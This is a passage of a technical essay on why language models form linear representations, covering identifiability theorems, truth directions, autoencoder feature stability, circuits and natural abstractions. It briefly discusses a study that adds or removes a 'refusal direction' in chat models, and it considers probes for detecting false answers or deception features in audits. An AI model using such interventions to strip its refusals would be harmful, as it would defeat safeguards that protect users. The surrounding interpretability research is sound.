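To see why the symmetry produces a circle, place month i at the angle θ_i = 30° × i and write C(i − j) for the PMI of months i and j. The function C is symmetric and repeats every 12 months. Multiplying the PMI table by the list of cosines gives

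Σ_j C(i − j) cos θ_j = λ cos θ_i, with λ = Σ_m C(m) cos θ_m,

because the sine terms cancel when C is symmetric. The list of sines satisfies the same equation with the same λ. Both lists are therefore eigenvectors of the table. Word embeddings use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates, so two of the coordinates of month i are proportional to cos θ_i and sin θ_i. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

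Waves that complete two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues are smaller. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months decays roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the decay length is half a year, their formula gives the yearly wave about 3.7 times as much variance as the half-yearly one. So a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle, and further components add ripples. For years in history, which do not repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

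A linear probe can still read the year from this curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as 1/r when it uses the first r components. For places on a map, which have two coordinates, the bound is 1/√r. A linear probe for dates or locations can therefore succeed even if the representation is strongly curved.

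The circle of months remains after all month pairs are deleted because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted month pairs fill only 144 entries. Karkada and colleagues could recover the order of the months from a handful of highly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

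The proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, but not transformers, which can change a word's representation based on context. For example, when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months became more circular over successive layers.

### Matching log-odds in next-token prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to next-token prediction. In its model, each token corresponds to a combination c of hidden binary concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The probability of each token depends only on the concepts the context has fixed.

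Take a concept such as gender, and suppose the model gives the same log-odds of male to female in every context that doesn't determine the next token's gender, whatever the token's other concepts are. This holds when gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the true probabilities. The log-ratio of the probabilities of "king" and "queen" then equals that of "man" and "woman" in every such context. By the same argument as for Lemma 8, the unembedding difference between "king" and "queen" has the same projection onto the span of these contexts' embeddings as the difference between "man" and "woman".

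The assumption concerns only probabilities, so the conclusion holds in every equivalent model. But the theorem covers only contexts that share the same log-odds of gender. If 60% of the relevant tokens are male, the log-odds are 0.41 in all of these contexts. If the split is even, the log-odds and the projected steps are both zero, so the steps are parallel only in a trivial sense. The theorem does not cover contexts that determine the gender, which a gender direction should distinguish from each other.

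### What gradient descent adds

In a context that settles the gender, one of the two tokens has a true probability of zero. The softmax can't produce a zero, so training keeps pushing the log-ratio of the two tokens' predicted probabilities towards infinity. Infinitely many directions allow this, and Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent converges to one of them.

Suppose that contexts fixing the gender as male have the embedding (1, 0.5) and those fixing it as female have (−1, 0.5). Let Δ = (a, b) be the step from a female token to its male counterpart. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified loss, which here is

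exp(−a − 0.5b) + exp(−a + 0.5b).

The first term is small when the model favors the male token in male contexts, and the second when it favors the female token in female contexts. The steps (t, t) and (t, −t) both drive the loss to zero as t grows. But gradient descent shrinks b towards zero while increasing a without bound, so the direction of every step approaches (1, 0). If the step from "queen" to "king" starts at (1, 1) and the step from "woman" to "man" starts at (1, −1), they become parallel in the limit.

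In general, gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction that separates the two kinds of context with the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts' embeddings, so it is the same for every pair of tokens that differ in the concept. Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed embeddings. If the embeddings are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the step between the two kinds of context also aligns with the step between the tokens.

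In the simulations, concepts depended on each other in randomly chosen ways, so the log-odds generally did not match. The models had three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. After training on every possible context, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 among unembeddings, among embeddings and between the two. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern, so the effect does not depend on plain gradient descent.

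The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding differences between sentences and their translations, then compared the resulting embedding step with the unembedding steps for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish embedding step matched the French–Spanish unembedding step better than it matched those for unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

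Whether this account attributes parallel steps to the distribution or to training depends on whether one means the distribution of the text or the model's own. A model can fit the text without parallel steps. If the steps are (t, t) and (t, −t), the log-ratios of the two word pairs are 1.5t and 0.5t in male contexts and −0.5t and −1.5t in female ones, so they are not proportional. With t = 20, the wrong token in each pair is at least 22,000 times less probable than the right one, so a model with these steps fits the text almost perfectly. The network that gradient descent finds fits the text just as well but gives different probabilities to tokens that never occur. All models equivalent to that network have its parallel steps within N.

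The alignment between embeddings and unembeddings depends on training in a stronger sense, because even an exactly equivalent model can lack it. In the first four-word model, the steering vector that raises f2 is parallel to the superlative step between unembeddings, but in the second model they are 45 degrees apart.

### Embeddings as log posterior probabilities

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also assumes hidden concepts, but allows them to have more than two values and to depend on one another in any way. The concepts generate both the context and the next token, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same text. Given the concepts, the context provides no further information about the next token.

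The derivation uses p(c|x), the posterior probability that the concepts have the combination of values c after one has read the context x. By Bayes' rule,

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y)

for every c that is possible given x and y. Average this equation over c with weights p(c|y), and then subtract the corresponding equation for the reference token y0. The left-hand side becomes the log-ratio of y to y0, so

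f(x)·g0(y) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x) + b_y − r_y(x).

The constant b_y does not depend on the context, and r_y(x) collects the terms that involve log p(c|x, y). If the unembedding differences span the space, we can choose d tokens and solve the d equations for f(x), as in the proof of the linear theorem. This gives

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b − remainder,

where log p(c|x) now stands for the list of log posterior probabilities of all combinations.

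The remainder disappears if each chosen token belongs to only one combination of concepts. The token then determines the concepts, so p(c|x, y) is 1 for that combination and its logarithm is 0. Without the remainder, each log-ratio equals the difference between two log posterior probabilities plus a constant.

When tokens are ambiguous, Liu and colleagues need two more conditions to make the remainder small. Let ε be the uncertainty about the concepts that remains given both the context and the token. First, the chosen tokens must suggest nearly the same distribution over concepts, with a difference that shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|. Second, log p(c|x, y) and log p(c|x, y0) must differ by at most δ for every relevant combination, where δ approaches zero.

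The second condition leaves little for the approximation to explain. By Bayes' rule, the difference that it limits equals

log [p(y|c) / p(y0|c)] − log [p(y|x) / p(y0|x)].

The first of these terms does not depend on the context, so if the same combination c is relevant in two contexts, the log-ratio of y to y0 can differ by at most 2δ between them. As δ approaches zero, the chosen tokens' log-ratios become the same in all such contexts, and the concepts have almost no effect on them. The theorem is more informative when some tokens identify particular combinations.

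If the formula holds, linear structure follows. Two contexts that differ in only one concept have nearly the same log posterior probabilities for the other concepts, so the difference between their embeddings depends only on that one concept. For a binary concept, Liu and colleagues reduce this difference to a single direction and show that a linear classifier can separate the concept's two values.

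They tested the classifier result on simulated data with random dependencies among the concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of observed variables, as expected if more text leaves less uncertainty about the concepts. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia, they used the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed the difference between the vectors of paired examples and trained a linear classifier on the same examples. After normalization, each classifier's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference for its own concept and were nearly perpendicular to the differences for the other concepts.

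This result is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it. The weight vector of a classifier that separates paired examples will usually point roughly along the difference between them, whether or not the embeddings encode log posteriors. Unrelated directions are also nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

Under the theorem, linearity is a property of the distribution, since any equivalent model with sufficiently varied unembeddings satisfies the same formula with a different A. The theorem does not establish whether the hidden concepts match anything in the world.

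### A linear direction for truth

The truth of a statement rarely determines the next token on its own, so it is less obvious why a model should represent truth linearly. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that recognizes a false statement can better predict the statement that follows.

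They looked for this pattern in a corpus of 2,913 news articles that labels whether each mentioned event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the mentions were labeled as certainly not having happened. The probability that two mentions from the same article both had this label was 0.09%, about twice what independence would predict. This is indirect evidence that falsehoods cluster, because an accurate report that an event did not happen also receives the label.

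To study the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a share ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible attributes, recognizing whether the first attribute is correct lowers the loss on the second by the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

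In a one-layer version, the network learns to add a vector for the attribute it predicts from the subject and subtract a vector for the attribute that appears in the text. These vectors cancel when the statement is true, but both remain when it is false, which makes the total vector longer. The network then normalizes the vector's length.

Suppose every sequence's vector has a component of 1 in some shared direction, and a false statement adds a perpendicular component of length 2. Before normalization, a probe for the shared direction gives 1 for both true and false statements. After normalization, it still gives 1 for true statements but 1/√5, or about 0.45, for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, a linear probe can separate true from false statements at the first attribute with normalization but not without it. Normalization also raises the probability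 the model assigns to memorized facts when they follow a true statement, because it scales up the shorter vector.

The direction appears late in training. In a one-layer transformer with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the network memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. True and false sequences abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network became less confident in memorized facts when they followed a false statement. Transformers with two to nine layers, trained on simple factual sentences in English, went through the same two phases.

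Llama-3-8B shows some of the predicted behavior. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false representations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues still consider the toy model a proof of concept and do not expect real models to use exactly the same mechanism.

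The text gives a model a reason to track truth, but does not require it to represent truth as a linear direction. Consider an ideal predictor just before the second attribute. After a true first statement, the correct attribute is far more probable than the others, which are all equally probable. After a false one, all attributes are equally probable. The log-ratios between attributes in the false case are therefore the average of those in the true cases, taken across all attributes. A linear probe on these log-ratios that scores every true case as positive must also score the false case as positive.

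The one-layer model gets around this by using tokens that cannot occur at that point. It raises the scores of all attributes and lowers those of all subjects. Normalization widens this gap after a true statement, so the size of the gap indicates whether the first statement was true. As with gradient descent, another model could fit the data equally well with the same gap after true and false statements.

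At the first attribute, the next token is a random subject whether the statement is true or false, so the best prediction does not depend on truth. In some training runs, transformers with more than one layer encoded truth at the first attribute and copied it forward, while in others they encoded it only at the second subject. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ in whether a given position has a linear truth direction.

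### How much text does a linear relation need?

Linearity depends heavily on how often a fact appears in training text. Regularities in text cannot explain this alone, because multiplying the number of sentences about capitals by ten does not change what follows "The capital of France is". Researchers compared how often subjects and objects occur together in training text with how well a linear approximation captures the relation between them in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. They measured linearity by how often an edit computed from the approximation changed the model's answer to the intended one.

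In the OLMo models, this score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). The table gives the average number of co-occurrences above which a relation's mean score exceeded 90%.

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
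| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations above the threshold already had high scores after 41 billion tokens, long before training ended. OLMo-7B could also predict a relation accurately without representing it linearly. Given five examples, it named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the relation's linear score was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data.

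One explanation is that models learn frequent relations more accurately, so their predictions come closer to regularities already in the text. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, although both learned from versions of the same data. This suggests that model capacity also matters, but three models are too few to establish that.

The other explanation is that if "Paris" often appears soon after "France", the log-ratios after "France" already contain the answer to a question about capitals. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations whose answers already ranked highly under a neutral prompt tended to be more linear, which supports this explanation. One could separate the two explanations by training models on artificial facts and independently varying how often each fact is repeated and whether the object follows the subject without a question.

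### Do identifiability and emergence compete?

The accounts differ in how much they leave to training.

| Account | Source of the structure | Do all models with the same predictions have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | Text | Yes, within N, if next-token log-ratios have the same regularity |
| Smooth variation in time or space | Text | A linear probe for position: yes, if it reads only the part in M. An evenly spaced circle: no |
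| Matching log-odds | Text | Yes, within the span of the contexts that leave the concept open |
| Gradient descent, parallel steps | Training | Yes, within N, but other models can fit the text equally well without them |
| Gradient descent, embeddings aligned with unembeddings | Training | No |
| Log posterior probabilities | Text | Yes, if the models are diverse |
| Truth direction | Incentive from text, linear form from the network | Only if it lies in M |
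| Frequency | Text and training | Not established |

Identifiability and emergence are complementary for structure within the effective subspaces. The identifiability theorems connect a model's predictions to its vectors, regardless of how the model came to make those predictions. An emergence account then only has to explain why the predictions are regular, which the argument from sharing assumes. Independent attributes would be one reason, and gradient descent's treatment of impossible tokens would be another.

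Picozzi tested how much the text contributes, using pairs of artificial languages with matching token frequencies and entropy. Among networks that predicted equally well, switching languages produced more than 99% of the intended change in the geometry of the predictions, while switching architectures changed almost nothing. Accurate predictors should give this result, since the experiment compared their probabilities. The result leaves open how much training adds to the vectors themselves.

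Only training or architecture can explain structure that equivalent models need not share, such as the alignment of embeddings with unembeddings. Structure that depends on tokens with a true probability of zero is the hardest to classify, because the text doesn't limit how improbable a model should make them. One could study these cases by repeating Jiang and colleagues' simulations with a small probability added to every token. The log-ratios would then be finite, and a model with enough dimensions to match them exactly could have parallel steps within N only where the log-ratios were proportional. If the steps became much less parallel than in the original simulations, most of the original parallelism must have come from training.

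## Does an interpretability finding describe the network or the distribution it learned?

Suppose a researcher finds that the vectors from adjectives to their superlatives are parallel in a trained language model. This finding may describe English, the model's predictions, every network that makes those predictions, or only this network's weights, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

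| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | In English, the log-ratio of "easiest" to "easy" is proportional to that of "luckiest" to "lucky" | A large corpus |
| The model's distribution | The model's own log-ratios are proportional in this way | The model's output probabilities |
| Every network with that distribution | The superlative steps are parallel within N in all of them | The output probabilities and a theorem |
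| One network's weights | The superlative step is perpendicular to the step from "easy" to "lucky" | The weights |

The second and third claims imply each other, because parallel steps in N correspond exactly to proportional log-ratios. The first claim is separate, because a model can learn the text imperfectly and because its predictions can have regularities that the text does not require, such as those that gradient descent produces for tokens that never occur in a given context.

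A finding depends only on the learned distribution if the same analysis would give the same result on every network that produces the same next-token distribution. If even one such network would give a different result, the finding depends on the particular network.

For the last layer, we can build replacements by hand, for example by changing coordinates or adding a coordinate that has zero weight in every unembedding. Retraining the network from a different random seed is a flawed version of the test because it also changes the network's predictions, which may be why a finding disappears. The outcome also depends on which replacements we allow. For example, rotations preserve cosine similarities, but the shear in the four-word example does not.

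### What can a last-layer probe reveal?

In the proof of the linear theorem, the log-ratios of d suitable tokens after a context x formed the list ℓ(x) = Uᵀf(x), where the columns of U are the tokens' unembedding differences. In a diverse model U is invertible, so a linear probe with weights w and bias b gives

w·f(x) + b = (U⁻¹w)·ℓ(x) + b.

The probe's score is therefore a weighted sum of log-ratios plus a constant, and anyone who knows the output probabilities can compute it without seeing the network. In the second four-word model, for example, the probe w = (1, 1) reads f2. The columns of U are (1, 0) for "lucky" and (1, 1) for "easiest", so U⁻¹w = (0, 1), and the probe's score is the log-ratio of "easiest" to "easy". The score of a probe trained on human labels can also be computed from the output probabilities. So can the output of a nonlinear classifier, because the log-ratios determine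 the whole embedding.

The exact probabilities contain much more information than the text a user sees. If a token's log-ratio is −20, it is about 485 million times less probable than the reference token and will almost never appear in a sample. Access to the last layer can therefore be very useful, even though it provides no information beyond the complete distribution.

An exact relational probe, as Marconato and colleagues define it, reproduces the model's own replies, so it cannot reveal a belief that those replies don't express. If a fitted probe's output differs from the model's reply on a new text, the simplest explanation is that the fit fails on that text.

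A probe trained on human labels can detect false answers that the relational probe misses. Suppose a model always answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true, with a log-ratio of "yes" to "no" of 5. But directly after the statement, before any question, the log-ratio of "However" to "Indeed" is 1 if the statement is false and −1 if it is true. The relational probe gives 5 for every statement, while a probe trained on labels can separate the true statements from the false ones. Anyone can also separate them by comparing the probabilities of "However" and "Indeed". In a diverse model, a last-layer probe can detect a false answer only if it can already be detected from the model's other predictions.

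### What looking inside still adds

This argument relies on the matrix U, which connects the last layer to the outputs. No such matrix exists for inner layers, and the theorem that covers them requires assumptions that transformers are unlikely to meet.

Suppose a transformer has read the first line of a poem and already selected a rhyme for the end of the second. If the rhyme hardly affects the next word, the last-layer embedding may contain almost no trace of it. The inner layers can still hold it, because the computations for later tokens use the inner vectors of earlier ones. A probe on those layers might find the rhyme several words before it appears. Another network could produce the same probabilities but select the rhyme only at the end of the line.

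Unused components of the last layer can also hold information that the next-token probabilities lack, as when the extra coordinate recorded whether two sentences were in the same language.

If a finding holds in every network that produces the same distribution, the distribution determines it, so in principle one could obtain it from the outputs alone. Otherwise, some equivalent network lacks it. In practice, looking inside a network may still be the easier way to discover a shared property, because an embedding summarizes the log-ratios of the entire vocabulary in a few thousand numbers.

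### What a claim has to specify

Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about a representation should specify four things:

- the transformations that count as mere changes of description
- the kind of object that represents the concept, such as a displacement, a line or a probe
- the procedure that produces the object
- the property that the researcher claims the object has

The object that the procedure produces must change along with the coordinates. A difference between group averages does this, but a principal component generally does not. The transformation must also not change whether the claimed property holds.

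A researcher could satisfy these conditions trivially by allowing no transformations. Yao and colleagues therefore add that the list of allowed transformations must include every one the architecture permits that leaves the network's function unchanged. Beyond this minimum, a claim is stronger if it holds under more transformations.

Probe weights and steering vectors change differently between equivalent models. If we double all embeddings and halve all unembeddings, for example, steering vectors double while probe weights halve. Probe weights used as a steering vector then shift the embeddings by only a quarter as much, relative to the embeddings' size. Yao and colleagues accept comparing the directions of the two by cosine similarity, provided that only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling count as changes of description. Using the weights themselves as a steering vector also requires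 a fixed scale. One study they discuss avoids this problem by normalizing the chosen direction and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the network's vectors along it.

Yao and colleagues take their main example from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of why chat models refuse harmful requests. That study computes a difference between average internal vectors and adds it to the model's vectors, which treats the difference as a displacement whose length and sign matter. It also removes each vector's component along the difference, and here only the line matters, not the length or sign. Both interventions work, but Yao and colleagues argue that together they do not establish a single "refusal direction" without an account of how the displacement and the line are related.

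The result of removing a component also depends on which directions count as perpendicular. In the first four-word model, removing the embedding (1, 2)'s component along (0, 1), the steering vector for superlatives, leaves (1, 0) and makes "easiest" and "easy" equally probable. The second model embeds the same context at (1, 1), and its steering vector is also (0, 1). Removing that component also leaves (1, 0), but "easiest" is still about 2.7 times as probable as "easy". Rotations do not cause this discrepancy, so the intervention can be well defined under the coordinate changes that a standard transformer allows between its blocks.

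The architecture allows more freedom inside an attention head, which compares tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In the basic design, multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every output the same but changes the angles between the keys. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom without removing it. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it can discard different tokens in two versions of a network that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues dispute that these angles can explain what the head computes, not that KeyDiff works.

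### Do learned features survive a second run?

A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's vectors as sums of directions, which researchers call "features". Before replacing the language model, one can try the easier test of training the autoencoder again on the same model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one to detect it and one to reconstruct it. Paulo and Belrose paired the two autoencoders' features one to one, once using each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at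 least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoder training runs, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that people would recognize as meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it.

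Since the language model stayed the same, a feature that appears in only one run depends partly on the analysis, and even the network's weights do not fully determine it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

The results are less discouraging for the features that matter most to the reconstruction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They used a looser matching rule that compared only the reconstruction vectors. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times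 as many of them as stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often find the same subspace but divide it differently. For example, one run might use the three coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and another might use the perpendicular directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none counts as a match, although both sets span the same space. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run lay mostly in a subspace that also fitted the unstable features of other runs. But that subspace had an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space, so some overlap is to be expected.

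A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's vectors well even if its features are not reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's vectors with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good as the larger autoencoder's, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all optimal dictionaries contain the same features.

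Design choices also affect how consistent features are across runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely measure this consistency, reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different runs on language-model vectors.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features may exist even though autoencoders disagree. They assume that a model's vectors have the form

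f(x) = z1(x)a1 + … + zn(x)an,

where a1, …, an are fixed directions of length 1 and the coefficients are never negative. For any text, at most K of the coefficients are nonzero. They also assume that there is a constant γ > 0 such that the sum v1a1 + … + vnan is at least γ times as long as the list v whenever v has at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different lists of K coefficients differ in at most 2K places, so they cannot produce the same vector.

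If the texts include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied strengths, any other dictionary with n features that describes every text exactly using at most K of them is the same as this one apart from the order. Under the same condition, every dictionary needs at least K features for some texts, and one with fewer than n features in total needs at least 2K for some texts. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space, but describing a tree elsewhere then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

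Atomic features would also survive a change of coordinates. If f(x) = A f̃(x), then

f̃(x) = z1(x)A⁻¹a1 + … + zn(x)A⁻¹an,

so the same features are active on the same texts in both models. Rescaling the new directions to length 1 only multiplies each feature's coefficient by a constant, and the condition on 2K entries still holds with a smaller γ. If the last-layer embeddings of a diverse language model had atomic features, all equivalent models of the same dimension would therefore share them.

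To explain why autoencoders learn different features, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of size m, too small to hold every atomic feature, still recovers the most common ones. It recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all features outside the m most common. Its other entries can be mixtures of features, which may differ from one run to another.

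They tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this, although the effect vanished when the smaller autoencoders could use more features at once.

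Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap in larger dictionaries, which is compatible with the theory because the number of shared features can grow while the fraction of features that are shared falls. For example, if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. Quadrupling the dictionary then doubles the number of features covered but halves the fraction covered. The theory also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features are active more often than unstable ones.

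Still, persistent directions are only indirect evidence for atomic features, because common patterns in the data could lead autoencoders to learn the same directions even if the vectors have no exact sparse decomposition. Peng and colleagues also did not test the inner layers of language models, which they name as a next step. A useful experiment would be to train much larger dictionaries on GPT-2 from many random seeds, with enough active features per token. If Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable subspaces broke up into stable features, that would support the atomic theory. If the subspaces kept splitting differently from seed to seed, they might contain no unique features.

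### How many circuits perform one task?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is meant to explain how the network performs a task. Circuits fail the replacement test almost by definition, since an equivalent network can have different components. Whether a single network's weights determine the circuit is a separate question.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for explanations of their behavior. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per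 circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and together they could be placed in 159 different ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

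Large language models can also contain several circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a standard test in which a model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that performs the task when all others are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, less than 4% of the total each, and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time.

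Chen and colleagues conclude that each set is one valid realization of the task and that neither is "the" mechanism. But a set of connections that works in isolation may not be what the full network relies on. When the researchers kept everything except the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second set remained. The second set therefore works alone but not when most of the network is present. An optimizer choosing among more than 30,000 connections may partly construct a solution rather than find an existing one.

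According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a model also uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version often fails on another. But some components recur across tasks and languages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Gemma 2B in which the circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish were very similar and relied on a shared direction that represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

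### Is one network enough for a safety audit?

On one view, a finding is about the model only if it would also hold for any other network that learned the same distribution, and all other findings are incidental results of the network's parameters. The opposing view is that a safety audit concerns the particular network people will use, so facts about its weights are what the auditor needs. Yao and colleagues accept such facts as legitimate and object only when researchers extend them to other networks without showing that they are stable across training runs. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic position, in which an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network.

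The second view is right about audits, because two networks that make identical predictions can respond differently to the same further training. Suppose we train only the unembeddings to make a token more probable after a context x. One step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of f(x) to the token's unembedding, so its score after another context x' changes in proportion to f(x)·f(x'). In the first four-word model, two contexts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0, so training on one leaves the token's score after the other unchanged. In the second model, which makes the same predictions before this training, the embeddings are (1, −1) and (0, 1), whose dot product is −1, so the score after the other context falls. An auditor who wants to know how safety training will generalize therefore needs facts that equivalent networks do not share.

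Researchers auditing a single network still have to show that their results do not depend on one run of the analysis. Some hope to list all of a model's features and check, for example, that it will never lie. A deception-related feature found in one dictionary can be a useful lead, and interventions can test whether it affects the network's behavior. Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence that the network lacks one, because a dictionary trained with a different random seed might have included it.

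## Do shared linear properties support the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Models that make the same predictions share certain linear properties. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the much broader claim that many kinds of learners would arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favors them.

### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and divided it into three claims:

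- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, has a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only its angle of rotation. Noise and chaos wipe out almost all the other details before they can affect anything distant. Any learner that has to predict the gearbox therefore benefits from tracking the angle. If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will have concepts such as "tree" or "person" that people can specify precisely. Wentworth expects this would make alignment much simpler.

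*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed review of this research program, adds that the natural concepts must be roughly discrete. One learner could track a gear's speed and temperature, while another tracked only some weighted sum of the two. If every weighted sum were equally natural, there would be a continuous range of concepts, and two learners would have no reason to pick the same one. Wentworth defends discreteness in the comments on his post, arguing that someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but two people who have it will not have concepts of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different. Discreteness would explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples.

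### Natural latents

To make the idea precise, divide what an agent observes into two parts, X1 and X2, such as the two paragraphs on a page. A latent Λ is a variable that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).
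- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = φ1(X1) = φ2(X2) for some functions φ1 and φ2.

Suppose the two paragraphs are always in the same language, English or Italian, and on the same topic, cooking or sport, but are otherwise unrelated. The language is redundant, because a reader can identify it from either paragraph. Language alone doesn't mediate, because two English paragraphs still share a topic. The pair (language, topic) meets both conditions, so it is a natural latent. The full text of the first paragraph mediates but is not redundant, because a reader can't recover its exact wording from the second.

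Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. Approximate ones are more common. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. The bias of a die is a similar case, because the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. (No finite number of rolls determines every digit of the bias, so redundancy can hold only for a rounded value.)

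### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

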